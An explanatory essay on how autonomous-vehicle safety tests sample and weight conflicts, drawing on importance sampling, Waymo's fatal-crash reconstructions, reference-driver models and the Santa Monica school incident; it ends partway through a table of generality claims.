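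Data from Nuro show how much the choice of shares can matter. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates the chance that a human driver would collide in a given conflict. The method adds these chances together, so two conflicts that each have a 50% chance count together as one collision. When tested on 17 collisions and 65 near-collisions from SHRP 2, it predicted 17.15 collisions, within 1% of the true number.

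The close match between predicted and actual collisions depends on the ratio of near-collisions to collisions in the sample. The method predicted 12.6 collisions among the 17 events that were collisions and 4.6 among the 65 near-collisions. The relevant part of the database, however, contained 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions, or about 15 near-collisions per collision, compared with fewer than four in the check. Weighted to those numbers, the same results would predict about 59 collisions where 33 occurred. This assumes that the selected events were typical, and the appropriate ratio may be lower, since the researchers used only near-collisions in which the other road user was at fault. On a set of dashcam videos with 131 collisions and 37 near-collisions, the method predicted 40% too few collisions. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to the high proportion of collisions,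 and conclude that accurate totals require a representative set of near-collisions.

### Importance sampling and accelerated evaluation

A tester who generates conflicts in a simulator can set the chance of every combination of speeds and distances. In importance sampling, the tester draws events from a distribution *q* that contains more dangerous cases than the distribution *p* found in traffic, then weights each result by *p*/*q*:

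crash probability ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if simulated event *x*ᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The example of methods A and B fits the same formula. Each class had a one-third chance in the test, so the weights are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 divided by one third, or 2.55, 0.3 and 0.15. The one strict condition is that *q* must give some chance to every event that could both occur in traffic and end in a crash.

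The technique is useful because crashes are rare. Estimating a crash probability to within 20% with 80% confidence takes about 41 crashes when events are drawn from ordinary traffic. If one event in a million ends in a crash, that requires about 41 million simulations. The ideal *q* would draw only crashes, in their natural proportions, and a single simulation would then give the exact answer. But constructing it requires knowing the crash probability in advance, so researchers look for approximations.

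Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied this idea to slower cars cutting in front of an automated vehicle (*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, 2016). They took about 174,000 such events from instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and fitted distributions to the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They then simulated a batch of events, shifted the distributions towards the events that had ended badly, and repeated this until the distributions stopped changing. The table gives the amount of driving needed to reach the precision described above.

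| Event | Ordinary driving (miles) | Accelerated (miles) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, defined here as coming within about 30 feet behind the other car, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the 2,770-fold speed-up came from simulating only the moments after a car cuts in and leaving out the 7.6 miles of driving between cut-ins. The automated vehicle was also a simple model, with cruise control and emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo.

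A companion paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, extended the method to car-following, where the lead car may speed up or brake at any moment. The method accelerated evaluation by factors of 300 to 100,000.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) builds libraries of critical scenarios. It scores each scenario by multiplying its frequency in traffic by the chance that a stand-in model of the vehicle would fail in it. For cut-ins, 184 of 3,420 combinations of gap and relative speed scored high enough to enter the library. The cut-in evaluation then took 51 tests, compared with 96,300 drawn from ordinary traffic. Testing whether a vehicle could leave a motorway at its exit took 2,600 tests instead of 660,000, and a car-following case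 took 50 instead of 18.75 million.

Such gains depend on how rare the failure is and on whether the tested vehicle fails in the same situations as the stand-in. In these early studies, both vehicles were fairly simple simulations. More recently, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where ordinary random simulation had found none. Finding these failures helps engineers repair the software, but estimating a failure rate also requires the weights and a trustworthy *p*.

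### Active sampling

A tester who chooses *q* badly can do worse than with a simple random sample, and *q* is hard to choose well before seeing any results. In active sampling, a machine-learning model predicts the outcomes of the remaining simulations from those already finished, and the tester uses the predictions to choose the next batch. Yang (2023), in *Safety Evaluation Using Counterfactual Simulations*, found that active sampling required almost 50% fewer simulations than traditional importance sampling in a test of emergency braking.

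In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) compared sampling methods in more detail. They started with 44 rear-end crashes from Volvo's Swedish accident database and replaced the driver of the following car with a model that could look away from the road for 67 different durations and brake at 15 different strengths, which gave 1,005 versions of each crash. They simulated every version with and without an emergency braking system, 88,440 simulations in all, and then measured how close each sampling method came to the full result using only some of the simulations.

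Their active method gives scenario *i* a selection probability proportional to

*w*ᵢ √(*h*ᵢ[(*ŷ*ᵢ − *μ*)² + *σ*²]),

where *w*ᵢ is how often that combination of glance and braking should occur, *h*ᵢ the predicted chance of a crash without the braking system, *ŷ*ᵢ the predicted outcome, *μ* the current estimate of the average and *σ* the typical prediction error. The method thus favours scenarios that are common, likely to produce a crash, and either unusual or hard to predict. This resembles Neyman allocation, with the machine-learning model in place of a pilot test.

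On its own, active sampling was more accurate than importance sampling for the same number of simulations, except in small samples. But with either of two simpler measures in place, importance sampling did about as well, and it is easier to implement. One measure was to sample each of the 44 crashes separately, so that all of them contributed equally. This was generally more accurate than correcting their contributions afterwards by post-stratification. The other was to skip simulations whose result followed from earlier ones. If a driver who looks away for two seconds still avoids the crash, so will one who looks away for one second and brakes just as hard. After 6,000 simulations, this rule had reduced the error of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the outcome measured.

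These gains are far smaller than the thousandfold speed-ups of accelerated evaluation, mainly because crashes were not rare here. About 38% of the simulations without emergency braking ended in one. Yang and colleagues also note that their methods estimate averages and may be poor at finding extreme cases. The value they estimated is an average over 44 crashes in Sweden, each involving a Volvo and a repair bill above €4,000, and better sampling of the simulations can't make those crashes represent any others.

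### The Michigan behavioural safety assessment

Researchers at the University of Michigan have since applied importance sampling to whole trips in simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers give every ADS two tests, one that uses real-world frequencies and one that omits them by design.

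The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test. It tests particular skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, by sampling both easy and hard cases, with more of the hard ones. The aim is to establish that the ADS avoids a collision throughout the tested range, so the share of failed cases does not estimate a crash rate.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. It first simulates ordinary traffic, in which drivers occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The frequency of these errors is adjusted until the simulated crashes match real statistics by type. At critical moments, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to endanger the ADS and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more probable. Each trip is weighted by the product, over all time steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

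*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. In the first, the system passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in the second test, it crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The laps also exposed faults in the system. For example, the car could get stuck in one small roundabout after replanning its path around another vehicle. The developers then fixed this fault.

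Liu and colleagues argue that their simulated traffic is realistic because its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to match real crash statistics. The agreement shows that the tuning worked, but an independent check would need data not used in the tuning, such as crashes from another town.

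Autoware was also not a demanding test of the acceleration. It crashed once every 330 miles, so about 14,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have given an estimate of its crash rate within 20% at 80% confidence. An ADS as safe as a human driver would need about 14 million miles, and the method would be far more useful there. The researchers gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the result excludes perception errors. The result also does not describe current software, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a preprint from May 2025, already reported a run of the same size.

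### Taking every conflict in a defined body of driving

A tester can avoid weights by including every conflict that occurs over a known number of miles. Each conflict then counts once, and the sample has the same mix of conflicts as the recorded driving.

Roy-Singh and colleagues replayed 250,000 miles of sensor data from Nuro's test vehicles in a simulator, with a newer version of the ADS in control. Other road users initiated 376 conflicts, and the ADS had a worse outcome than the modelled human driver in 13 of these (3.5%). The ADS initiated six more conflicts that had some chance of a collision. Those chances add up to an expected 0.4 collisions with an injury and 1.7 with property damage.

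Fractional counts make efficient use of rare events. In one of the six conflicts, the ADS stopped needlessly while turning into traffic. The model estimated an 8.5% chance of an injury and a 91.5% chance of no collision. An ordinary count of collisions would probably have left this conflict out.

The sample is complete only for those 250,000 miles, which Nuro's vehicles drove where the company sent them, mostly with expert safety drivers. The replay also changes the conflicts within those miles. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the other cars cannot react and may appear to cut in far more aggressively than any real driver would. Roy-Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes conflicts more frequent than on the road and can inflate the estimated risk, but they accept this because their main purpose is to find faults.

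A complete count is also subject to chance. Someone who observes six events can be 95% confident only that the long-run average for the same mileage lies between about 2 and 13. If a kind of event doesn't occur in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile. For 250,000 miles, that is one every 83,000 miles, whereas human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death only about once every 4.7 million miles. A complete record of 250,000 miles can thus give a good picture of the common conflicts but hardly any information about the most serious ones.

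### Where the frequencies come from

The frequencies of conflicts that end without a crash usually come from recorded driving. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) count how often each kind of scenario occurs per hour. They multiply this rate by the chance of a collision, which they obtain from simulation, and by the chance that a collision causes an injury. This gives an expected number of injuries per hour of driving, which can be compared with road statistics.

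If the events occur independently and at a constant rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and the relative standard error of a rate based on *k* events is 1/√*k*. In an earlier example, 63 hours of recordings contained 289 cut-ins, or 4.6 an hour, with a standard error of 6%. The rate for a type of conflict that occurred four times would have a standard error of 50%. Real traffic is less regular than this assumes, with more cut-ins in rush hour than at night, so the true uncertainty is larger.

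Crash frequencies come mainly from police reports. In a national sample, officials typically select areas, then police agencies within them, and then individual reports. If the chances of selection at the three stages are 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 3, a selected report has a weight of 150. The American crash sample described earlier has weights of this kind.

These weights match the sample to reported crashes only. Roy-Singh and colleagues cite government estimates that 55% of vehicles with property damage and 32% of injuries are missing from police reports. To correct for this, an analyst would multiply the number of reported vehicles by about 2.2 and the number of reported injuries by about 1.5.

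Insurance claims are another source and include some crashes that never reach the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews studies that compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, using a human benchmark adjusted to the postcodes where the robotaxis drive. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so the age of the human-driven cars made little difference in this comparison.

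Crash statistics can also guide a scenario generator without producing usable weights. The generator in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* closely reproduces the real-world share of each crash type, but it bases each event mainly on the traffic scene it starts from. Its output also contains far more collisions than the driving data it uses. Without a known selection probability for each event, a tester cannot convert the results into crashes per mile.

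### When weighting fails

If method A's test had included no pedestrians, the tester should report the range of possible scores. At injury shares, this runs from 54%, if A hit every pedestrian, to 94%, if it hit none. Dropping the class and rescaling the other two would give A a score of 90% instead of 82%, because it assumes that A handles pedestrians as well as it handles everyone else. The result for a class with no failures is also uncertain, since a system that avoids 40 collisions out of 40 may still have a true collision rate of about 7%.

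Papers on importance sampling often call their estimates unbiased, meaning unbiased for the traffic described by the model *p*, which may differ from real traffic. If the most dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the model, the real crash rate may be nearly twice the estimate. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) notes that testers cannot access the natural distribution directly and must use an estimate of it.

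The errors are likely to be largest for extreme behaviour, where data are scarcest. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), a simulation that described random variation in driving with a bell curve produced too many crashes to match the real rate, while one that used a power law was consistent with it. A tester can at least repeat the estimate with two or three distributions that fit ordinary driving about equally well. If the resulting crash rates differ widely, the data are not enough to determine the real rate.

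**Extreme weights.** In the cut-in library of Feng and colleagues, 5% of the tests come from outside the library, in case the tested vehicle fails where the stand-in did not. This gives every event the required chance of selection, so the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions. But a tester runs the method only once, and 3,236 scenarios share that 5%, so each has a chance of only about 1 in 65,000 per test. Suppose the vehicle crashes in one of these scenarios, which makes up 0.1% of real cut-ins. In 51 tests, the tester has a 99.9% chance of missing it, and the estimate may look precise although it is too low. If the scenario does come up, its weight is about 65, and the estimated crash probability becomes at least 65/51, or 127%.

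Long simulations make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If the natural probability is 1.25 times the test probability at each of 30 steps, the final weight is about 800; if it is 0.8 times, the final weight is about 0.001. Liu and colleagues limit this by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. Testers can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. In either case, testers should report the effective sample size and the share of the total that comes from the most heavily weighted event.

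Much of the Michigan work depends on driving around Ann Arbor. Both cut-in studies used data from the same 98 cars there, and the traffic simulation is meant to match Michigan crashes from 2016 to 2021. Frequencies from one university town may be badly wrong for San Francisco, and frequencies from 2016 may be wrong for Ann Arbor today because cars, cycling and road layouts change.

A tester who has kept the results for each class separate can reweight them for a new city without running more tests. In a city where 60% of conflicts are between vehicles, 15% involve a cyclist and 25% a pedestrian, method A would score 86.5% and method B 88.8%, so B would be the better choice. This assumes that each method's success rate within a class stays the same from city to city, which may not hold if the new city has wider roads, faster traffic or more people crossing at night. The ADS's own driving may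 also change how often each kind of conflict occurs.

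## How a driver's own behaviour changes which conflicts it meets

Two drivers on the same street can meet different conflicts. When a delivery van stops to let a pedestrian cross, one driver passes it at 30 mph and has to brake hard as the pedestrian appears. Another slows down when the van stops, and the pedestrian crosses without an emergency. Only the first driver's trip would appear in a database of conflicts. Frequencies from human driving therefore describe the conflicts that human drivers get into, and may be the wrong target for an ADS. A cautious ADS will enter fewer of these conflicts, while one that drives in unusual ways may cause conflicts that human drivers rarely meet.

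Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, distinguish conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance is ordinary careful driving, such as keeping a safe gap and not surprising other people. Collision avoidance is the urgent braking or swerving a driver needs once a conflict has begun. The paper counts braking as urgent above 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), so whether an event is a conflict can depend on the driver's response. Suppose a pedestrian behaves the same way in front of two drivers. If one brakes at 0.4 g and the other waits half a second longer and brakes at 0.6 g, only the second has had a conflict.

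### Conflict rate and crash chance

If a driver meets *e*ᵢ conflicts of type *i* per million miles and crashes in a share *p*ᵢ of them, then

crash rate = Σ *e*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

Scanlon and colleagues trace this approach to Najm and daSilva, who proposed it in 2000 to estimate the benefits of safety systems. Studies of driver assistance have mostly dealt with the second factor, because a human still does the driving and the system intervenes only in an emergency. An ADS does all the driving, so it can change both factors.

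The following figures, per million miles, are invented.

| Conflict | Human: conflicts | Human: crash chance | Human: crashes | ADS: conflicts | ADS: crash chance | ADS: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, with some warning | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian, no warning | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Following car too close when the driver brakes | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 40 | 5% | 2.0 |
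| Total | 60 | | 5.0 | 55 | | 4.25 |

A test that starts at the conflict measures only the chance that each kind of conflict ends in a crash. Combining these chances with the human driver's conflict rates gives a forecast of 4.5 crashes for the ADS, 10% fewer than for the human driver. The true reduction is 15%, so the forecast total is close, but the forecast for each kind of crash is badly wrong. Pedestrian crashes are forecast to fall from 4 to 3.5 but actually fall to 2.25, because the ADS slows down near stopped vans. Rear-end crashes are forecast to stay the same but actually double, because the ADS often brakes where the driver behind doesn't expect it.

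Caution can also make an ADS look worse than it is. This ADS hits the pedestrian in 15% of its pedestrian conflicts (2.25 of 15), compared with 10% for the human driver (4 of 40), although it does at least as well as the human in each type of conflict. It has avoided most of the easier conflicts by slowing down early, so most of those that remain are ones nobody could foresee.

An ADS can even do at least as well as the human driver in every class of conflict and still crash more often. If the ADS in the table provoked 60 conflicts with following cars instead of 40, it would have 5.25 crashes per million miles, compared with the human driver's 5.

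### Ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues simulated Waymo's system in real fatal crashes, letting it drive from well before the conflict. They requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The simulated system could replace only cars and other light vehicles, not motorcyclists, pedestrians or heavy vehicles. The researchers also left out vehicles on roads with limits above 45 mph and places where the current map did not fit the crash. This left 72 crashes, in which the system could replace 52 initiators and 39 responders.

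The simulated car drove as it normally would, so it kept to the speed limit even if the original driver had been speeding. Because of that difference alone, it might have reached the junction after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The system could still avoid the conflict by slowing early, but not merely because its normal speed brought it to the junction at a different time.

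As the initiator, the system avoided all 52 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for a large enough gap before turning left. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

The perfect score for initiators is good evidence that the software did not repeat these particular human errors. It is much weaker evidence that the software would start no conflicts, because it may make errors that human drivers rarely make. Scanlon and colleagues make the same point. Waymo has since had such problems. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past, or failed to stop fully for, school buses that were loading or unloading children. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, and two federal agencies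 opened investigations. Later that month, many Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. No crash from 2008 to 2017 could have included the hazard of a robotaxi stopped in a dark street.

Other drivers may also behave differently around an ADS. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some may misjudge what it is about to do, which would create new conflicts. Some old conflicts may disappear. For example, a driver may have turned left across the road only because an oncoming car was speeding, and might have waited for a car travelling at the limit. The simulation can't capture this, because the other vehicle always turns as it did in the original crash.

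### What a census of crashes omits

Chandler's fatal crashes look like an ideal representative sample, because Scanlon and colleagues took every case they could from an area where the system operated and so needed no survey weights. But they describe a trade-off they call the "ODD dilemma". A local set has the right mix of crashes but may be too small to include rare kinds, while a national database contains many more crashes but in a mix that may not suit the place where the ADS drives. For instance, crashes between crossing or turning vehicles made up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler than in the rest of the Phoenix area.

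But the census represents only human drivers' fatal crashes and omits every conflict they resolved. Suppose human drivers meet 10,000 conflicts with cars pulling out of driveways, and one of these ends in a fatal crash. An ADS that avoids that crash but has a fatal crash in three of the other 9,999 conflicts would score 100% on the census while tripling the number of fatal crashes. To find those three conflicts, a tester would need a sample of the conflicts that human drivers handled well.

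The census also makes the original drivers an easy standard to beat, because it includes only cases where they failed. An attentive human driver in the same situations would probably have avoided many of the crashes too. The police recorded many of those involved as impaired. In 2022, Waymo's researchers therefore repeated the responder analysis with a stricter comparison.

### Twelve collisions prevented against ten

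In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the system with NIEON, the attentive reference driver that Waymo also uses in its Collision Avoidance Testing. NIEON reacts when another road user's behaviour departs far enough from what a driver would expect, so its response time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

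The researchers excluded the three crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, leaving 36. In 20 of these, Waymo's system slowed or adjusted its path so early that no conflict arose. In the other 16, it prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the total risk of serious injury in those 16 conflicts by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

NIEON takes over from Waymo's system only when the conflict begins, so it starts with the system's speed and position. This design isolates the second factor in the crash rate, but it can produce odd results. In one of the original crashes, the human driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned left in front. Waymo's system approached at the limit. NIEON started at that speed and could not slow down enough before impact, so the attentive reference driver had a slightly higher risk of serious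 injury than the driver in the real crash.

The difference between 12 and 10 avoided collisions is too small to show which driver is better. With 16 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the system's success rate runs from about 50% to 90%, and NIEON's from about 39% to 82%. Both drivers faced the same conflicts, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. The system avoided every collision that NIEON avoided, plus two more. Even if the drivers were equally good, two conflicts in which only one of them avoided a collision would both favour the same driver half the time. If the pattern continued, with NIEON alone colliding in one conflict out of eight, the difference would become statistically clear after about 48 conflicts, which would take three decades of fatal crashes in Chandler at the rate in this study.

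The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence. Six conflicts ended in a collision for at least one of the two drivers, and the system had the lower injury risk in all six. Two equally good drivers would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. Both drivers avoided every collision in the seven pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts, so those conflicts do not show a difference between them.

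The study has no comparable benchmark for its much larger number, the 20 conflicts that never arose. NIEON is credited with avoiding all 20, as Waymo's system is, which brings their totals to 30 and 32 crashes avoided out of 36, respectively. Nobody simulated how many conflicts a careful human driver would have avoided by slowing down early. That driver might have avoided 15 or 25, and either figure would matter more to the overall comparison than the difference of two collisions between Waymo's system and NIEON.

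### A test-track conflict that never arose

A driver's early caution can also prevent a planned test from taking place. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when Waymo put its car through some of the hardest track tests for driver assistance. These came from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, and from draft procedures of NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

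In one test, a child mannequin runs out from behind two parked cars. The mannequin needs a run-up to reach the required speed, and Waymo's sensors detected it before it disappeared behind the cars. The Waymo vehicle kept tracking the mannequin and slowed down before it reappeared, so the emergency the test was meant to create never happened. In a similar test with a cyclist, the sensors detected the target over, between and underneath the parked cars. In a third test, they detected a stationary car over the top of the vehicle in front.

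The engineers then tried to force the conflicts. They parked extra vehicles beside the track, blocked the gaps underneath, and used a taller vehicle in front. They covered the road signs and deleted a side road and its stop sign from the map used by Waymo's car, because the car kept slowing for the junction. In the test where another car cuts in, they reduced the gap from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3. Waymo's car avoided contact in every version.

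A car can pass the original test by slowing early or by braking hard. The modified test prevents the car from slowing early, so it measures emergency braking more directly. A buyer or regulator would reasonably want both results, since a car that passes the original test only because it can see under parked vehicles may fail when something blocks the gap.

However, early slowing on a track isn't always foresight. Waymo's car sometimes slowed because it could not determine whether the parked cars were in a traffic lane, and the paper calls this slowing "spurious". On a busy road, the same slowing might surprise a following driver and start a conflict that the track test, with no following car, could not detect.

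Simulated tests also need a rule for scoring runs in which the conflict never arises. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden pedestrians, cyclists and cars to recorded traffic. It times each hazard against a fixed reference car, so that two systems under test face the same requested hazard. Some hazards stand still until the tested car reaches a set position and speed, and a car that slows enough may never trigger them. *OnCue* keeps these runs in the total but does not count them as successes.

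The success rate can depend heavily on how a tester counts runs in which no conflict arises. Suppose a car makes 100 runs, no conflict arises in 20, and the car responds safely in 72 of the other 80. Its success rate is 72% if the tester counts the 20 runs as failures, as Ma and colleagues do, 90% if the tester drops them, and 92% if the tester counts them as successes. The last rule credits a car for avoiding conflicts through caution, but it would also credit a car that never moved. A tester should at least report the number of runs without a conflict.

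### The reference drivers in a UN regulation

The choice of conflicts also affects evaluations of reference drivers. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver to guide decisions about which crashes such a driver could prevent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which another car had cut in.

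The first model, the CCDM, begins to react when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The delay is the same however fast the other car is moving sideways, so at 1.5 metres per second that car would move another 1.7 metres, about half the width of a lane, before the model could brake. The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) instead predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently or firmly depending on the danger.

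Olleja and colleagues started with 685 cut-ins, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data and kept 51. It had excluded cases at very low speed or on curves, cases that did not look dangerous, and cases in which the driver had swerved instead of braking or had been distracted. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mainly because of poor video, which left 38. In each of these, they removed the human driver's braking and let each model respond instead.

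| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Median timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The human drivers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, so the CCDM did worse than the people it was supposed to represent. In 14 events, the cars would have missed each other even if the driver had done nothing, so only 24 tested the models' ability to prevent a crash. The CCDM failed in three of those 24, or about 13%. With so few events, its true failure rate in such conflicts could be from about 3% to 32%.

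These human drivers have a perfect record because the researchers chose only near-crashes, so no model can avoid more collisions than they did. Chandler's fatal crashes have the opposite bias, since the original drivers had failed every time and almost any replacement would look better. The effect of selecting by outcome is probably small here, because only three events in the original pool (0.4%) were crashes. It does not seem enough to explain why the CCDM crashed three times in 38 events.

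Selection matters more for the timing results. Most events entered the database because the driver braked or swerved hard. A driver who saw the other car drifting across and eased off early would usually not have triggered the recording software. Olleja and colleagues therefore think the sample leans towards drivers of average or below-average safety. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers.

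If so, a careful driver should brake earlier than the people in the sample. This strengthens the case against the CCDM, which braked late even compared with them. It weakens the case against the FSM, which Olleja and colleagues describe as possibly "overly careful", because some of its early braking may be what a careful driver would do. But some of it still seems excessive. In five events, the FSM braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. The researchers warn that an ADS that braked like this could annoy its passengers and endanger surrounding traffic. We would need a sample that also included drivers who had slowed early to distinguish sensible anticipation from unnecessary braking.

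Errors in when a reference driver model reacts could affect which systems gain approval. If the model reacts too late, preventable crashes look unavoidable, and an ADS that has them is excused. A model that reacts too early may set a standard that no human could meet.

### Caution before the hazard is visible

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, and police did not report any injuries. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

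Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this comparison starts too late. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models like NIEON measure the response to a visible hazard but not whether the driver should already have been more careful. The street had other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, so a competent driver would have expected a child to appear and adjusted to the risk. Such a driver might also have taken another route, Koopman says in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution".

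According to the published speeds, the car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before hitting the child. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that began braking at the same point and equally hard, but from just under 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9), would have stopped before reaching the child. The speeds are approximate, so the exact margin is uncertain, but a slightly more cautious approach speed could have prevented the collision.

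This doesn't show that 17 mph was careless. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had already slowed for the school, and Waymo had not released video. Many human drivers might have been going faster. KQED quotes Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, who points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder. But Koopman compares the car with a careful driver, and other drivers' habits are a poor guide to what a careful driver would have done.

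Waymo's researchers had set out the main reply four years earlier, in 2022, when Scanlon and colleagues wrote that NIEON is a tool for evaluating collision avoidance only and proposed a separate reference model for conflict avoidance. They also treated anticipation and early slowing as essential to good driving. Slides by Victor, a co-author of both studies of Chandler's crashes, list conflict avoidance and collision avoidance as separate items to assess. On this view, Koopman expects NIEON to assess something that other tests are meant to assess.

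That is a good defence of the model, but a weaker defence of the statement about Santa Monica. A comparison "in the same situation" takes the approach speed as given, but the dispute is about whether that speed was appropriate. The 14 mph figure supports the claim that the system reacted faster than an attentive human would have, but not the claim that a careful human would have hit the child.

OnCue offers one way to find conflicts where this distinction matters. For each hidden hazard, the software searches up to 1,316 combinations of braking, acceleration and steering. If at least one avoids a collision after the hazard becomes visible, Ma and colleagues label the case "Reactive". If none does, but at least one would have worked had the hazard been visible through the obstruction, they label it "Anticipatory". A test that considers only responses made after the hazard becomes visible would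 class every Anticipatory case as unavoidable. The label doesn't prove that a careful driver would have avoided the collision, since a real driver can't see through an SUV and has to slow down on the suspicion that something is behind it.

Other researchers measure caution directly. In the Michigan competency test, Liu and colleagues record how close the ADS comes to a collision, how much room it leaves when it stops, and how widely it passes other road users. They grade its behaviour in each phase of the encounter on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, so a system that avoids every collision can still get a poor grade for its margins.

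Ultra-conservative driving also has drawbacks. Ma and colleagues trained one driving system on examples of safe responses to hidden hazards. Its collision rate in new Reactive tests fell by 54.8 percentage points, but when the hazard was removed, the system travelled 12.7 metres less in eight seconds than it had before the training. A reference model for conflict avoidance would have to specify how much delay is reasonable near a school, beside a row of parked cars or on an empty road.

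## Which claims of generality a sample supports

If an ADS avoids a collision in all 60 conflicts of a validation sample, its developer can say that it worked in those 60. The developer may want to make a much stronger claim, such as that the ADS will make the streets of a new city safer. The table lists five claims in order of strength and the premise each one adds.

| Claim | Added premise | Samples that can support it |
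|---|---|---|
| It worked in these events | The simulation and the scoring were sound | Any |
| It can work in events of these kinds | Success did not depend on a quirk of the tested events | Any, for the kinds it contains |
| It works at a stated rate in each kind | The events are random draws from their kind, or selection ignored difficulty | Representative, with enough events of each kind |
| It is better on average across the ODD | The tester knows each kind's share on the road and measures the comparison driver in the same way | Representative, directly or through weights |
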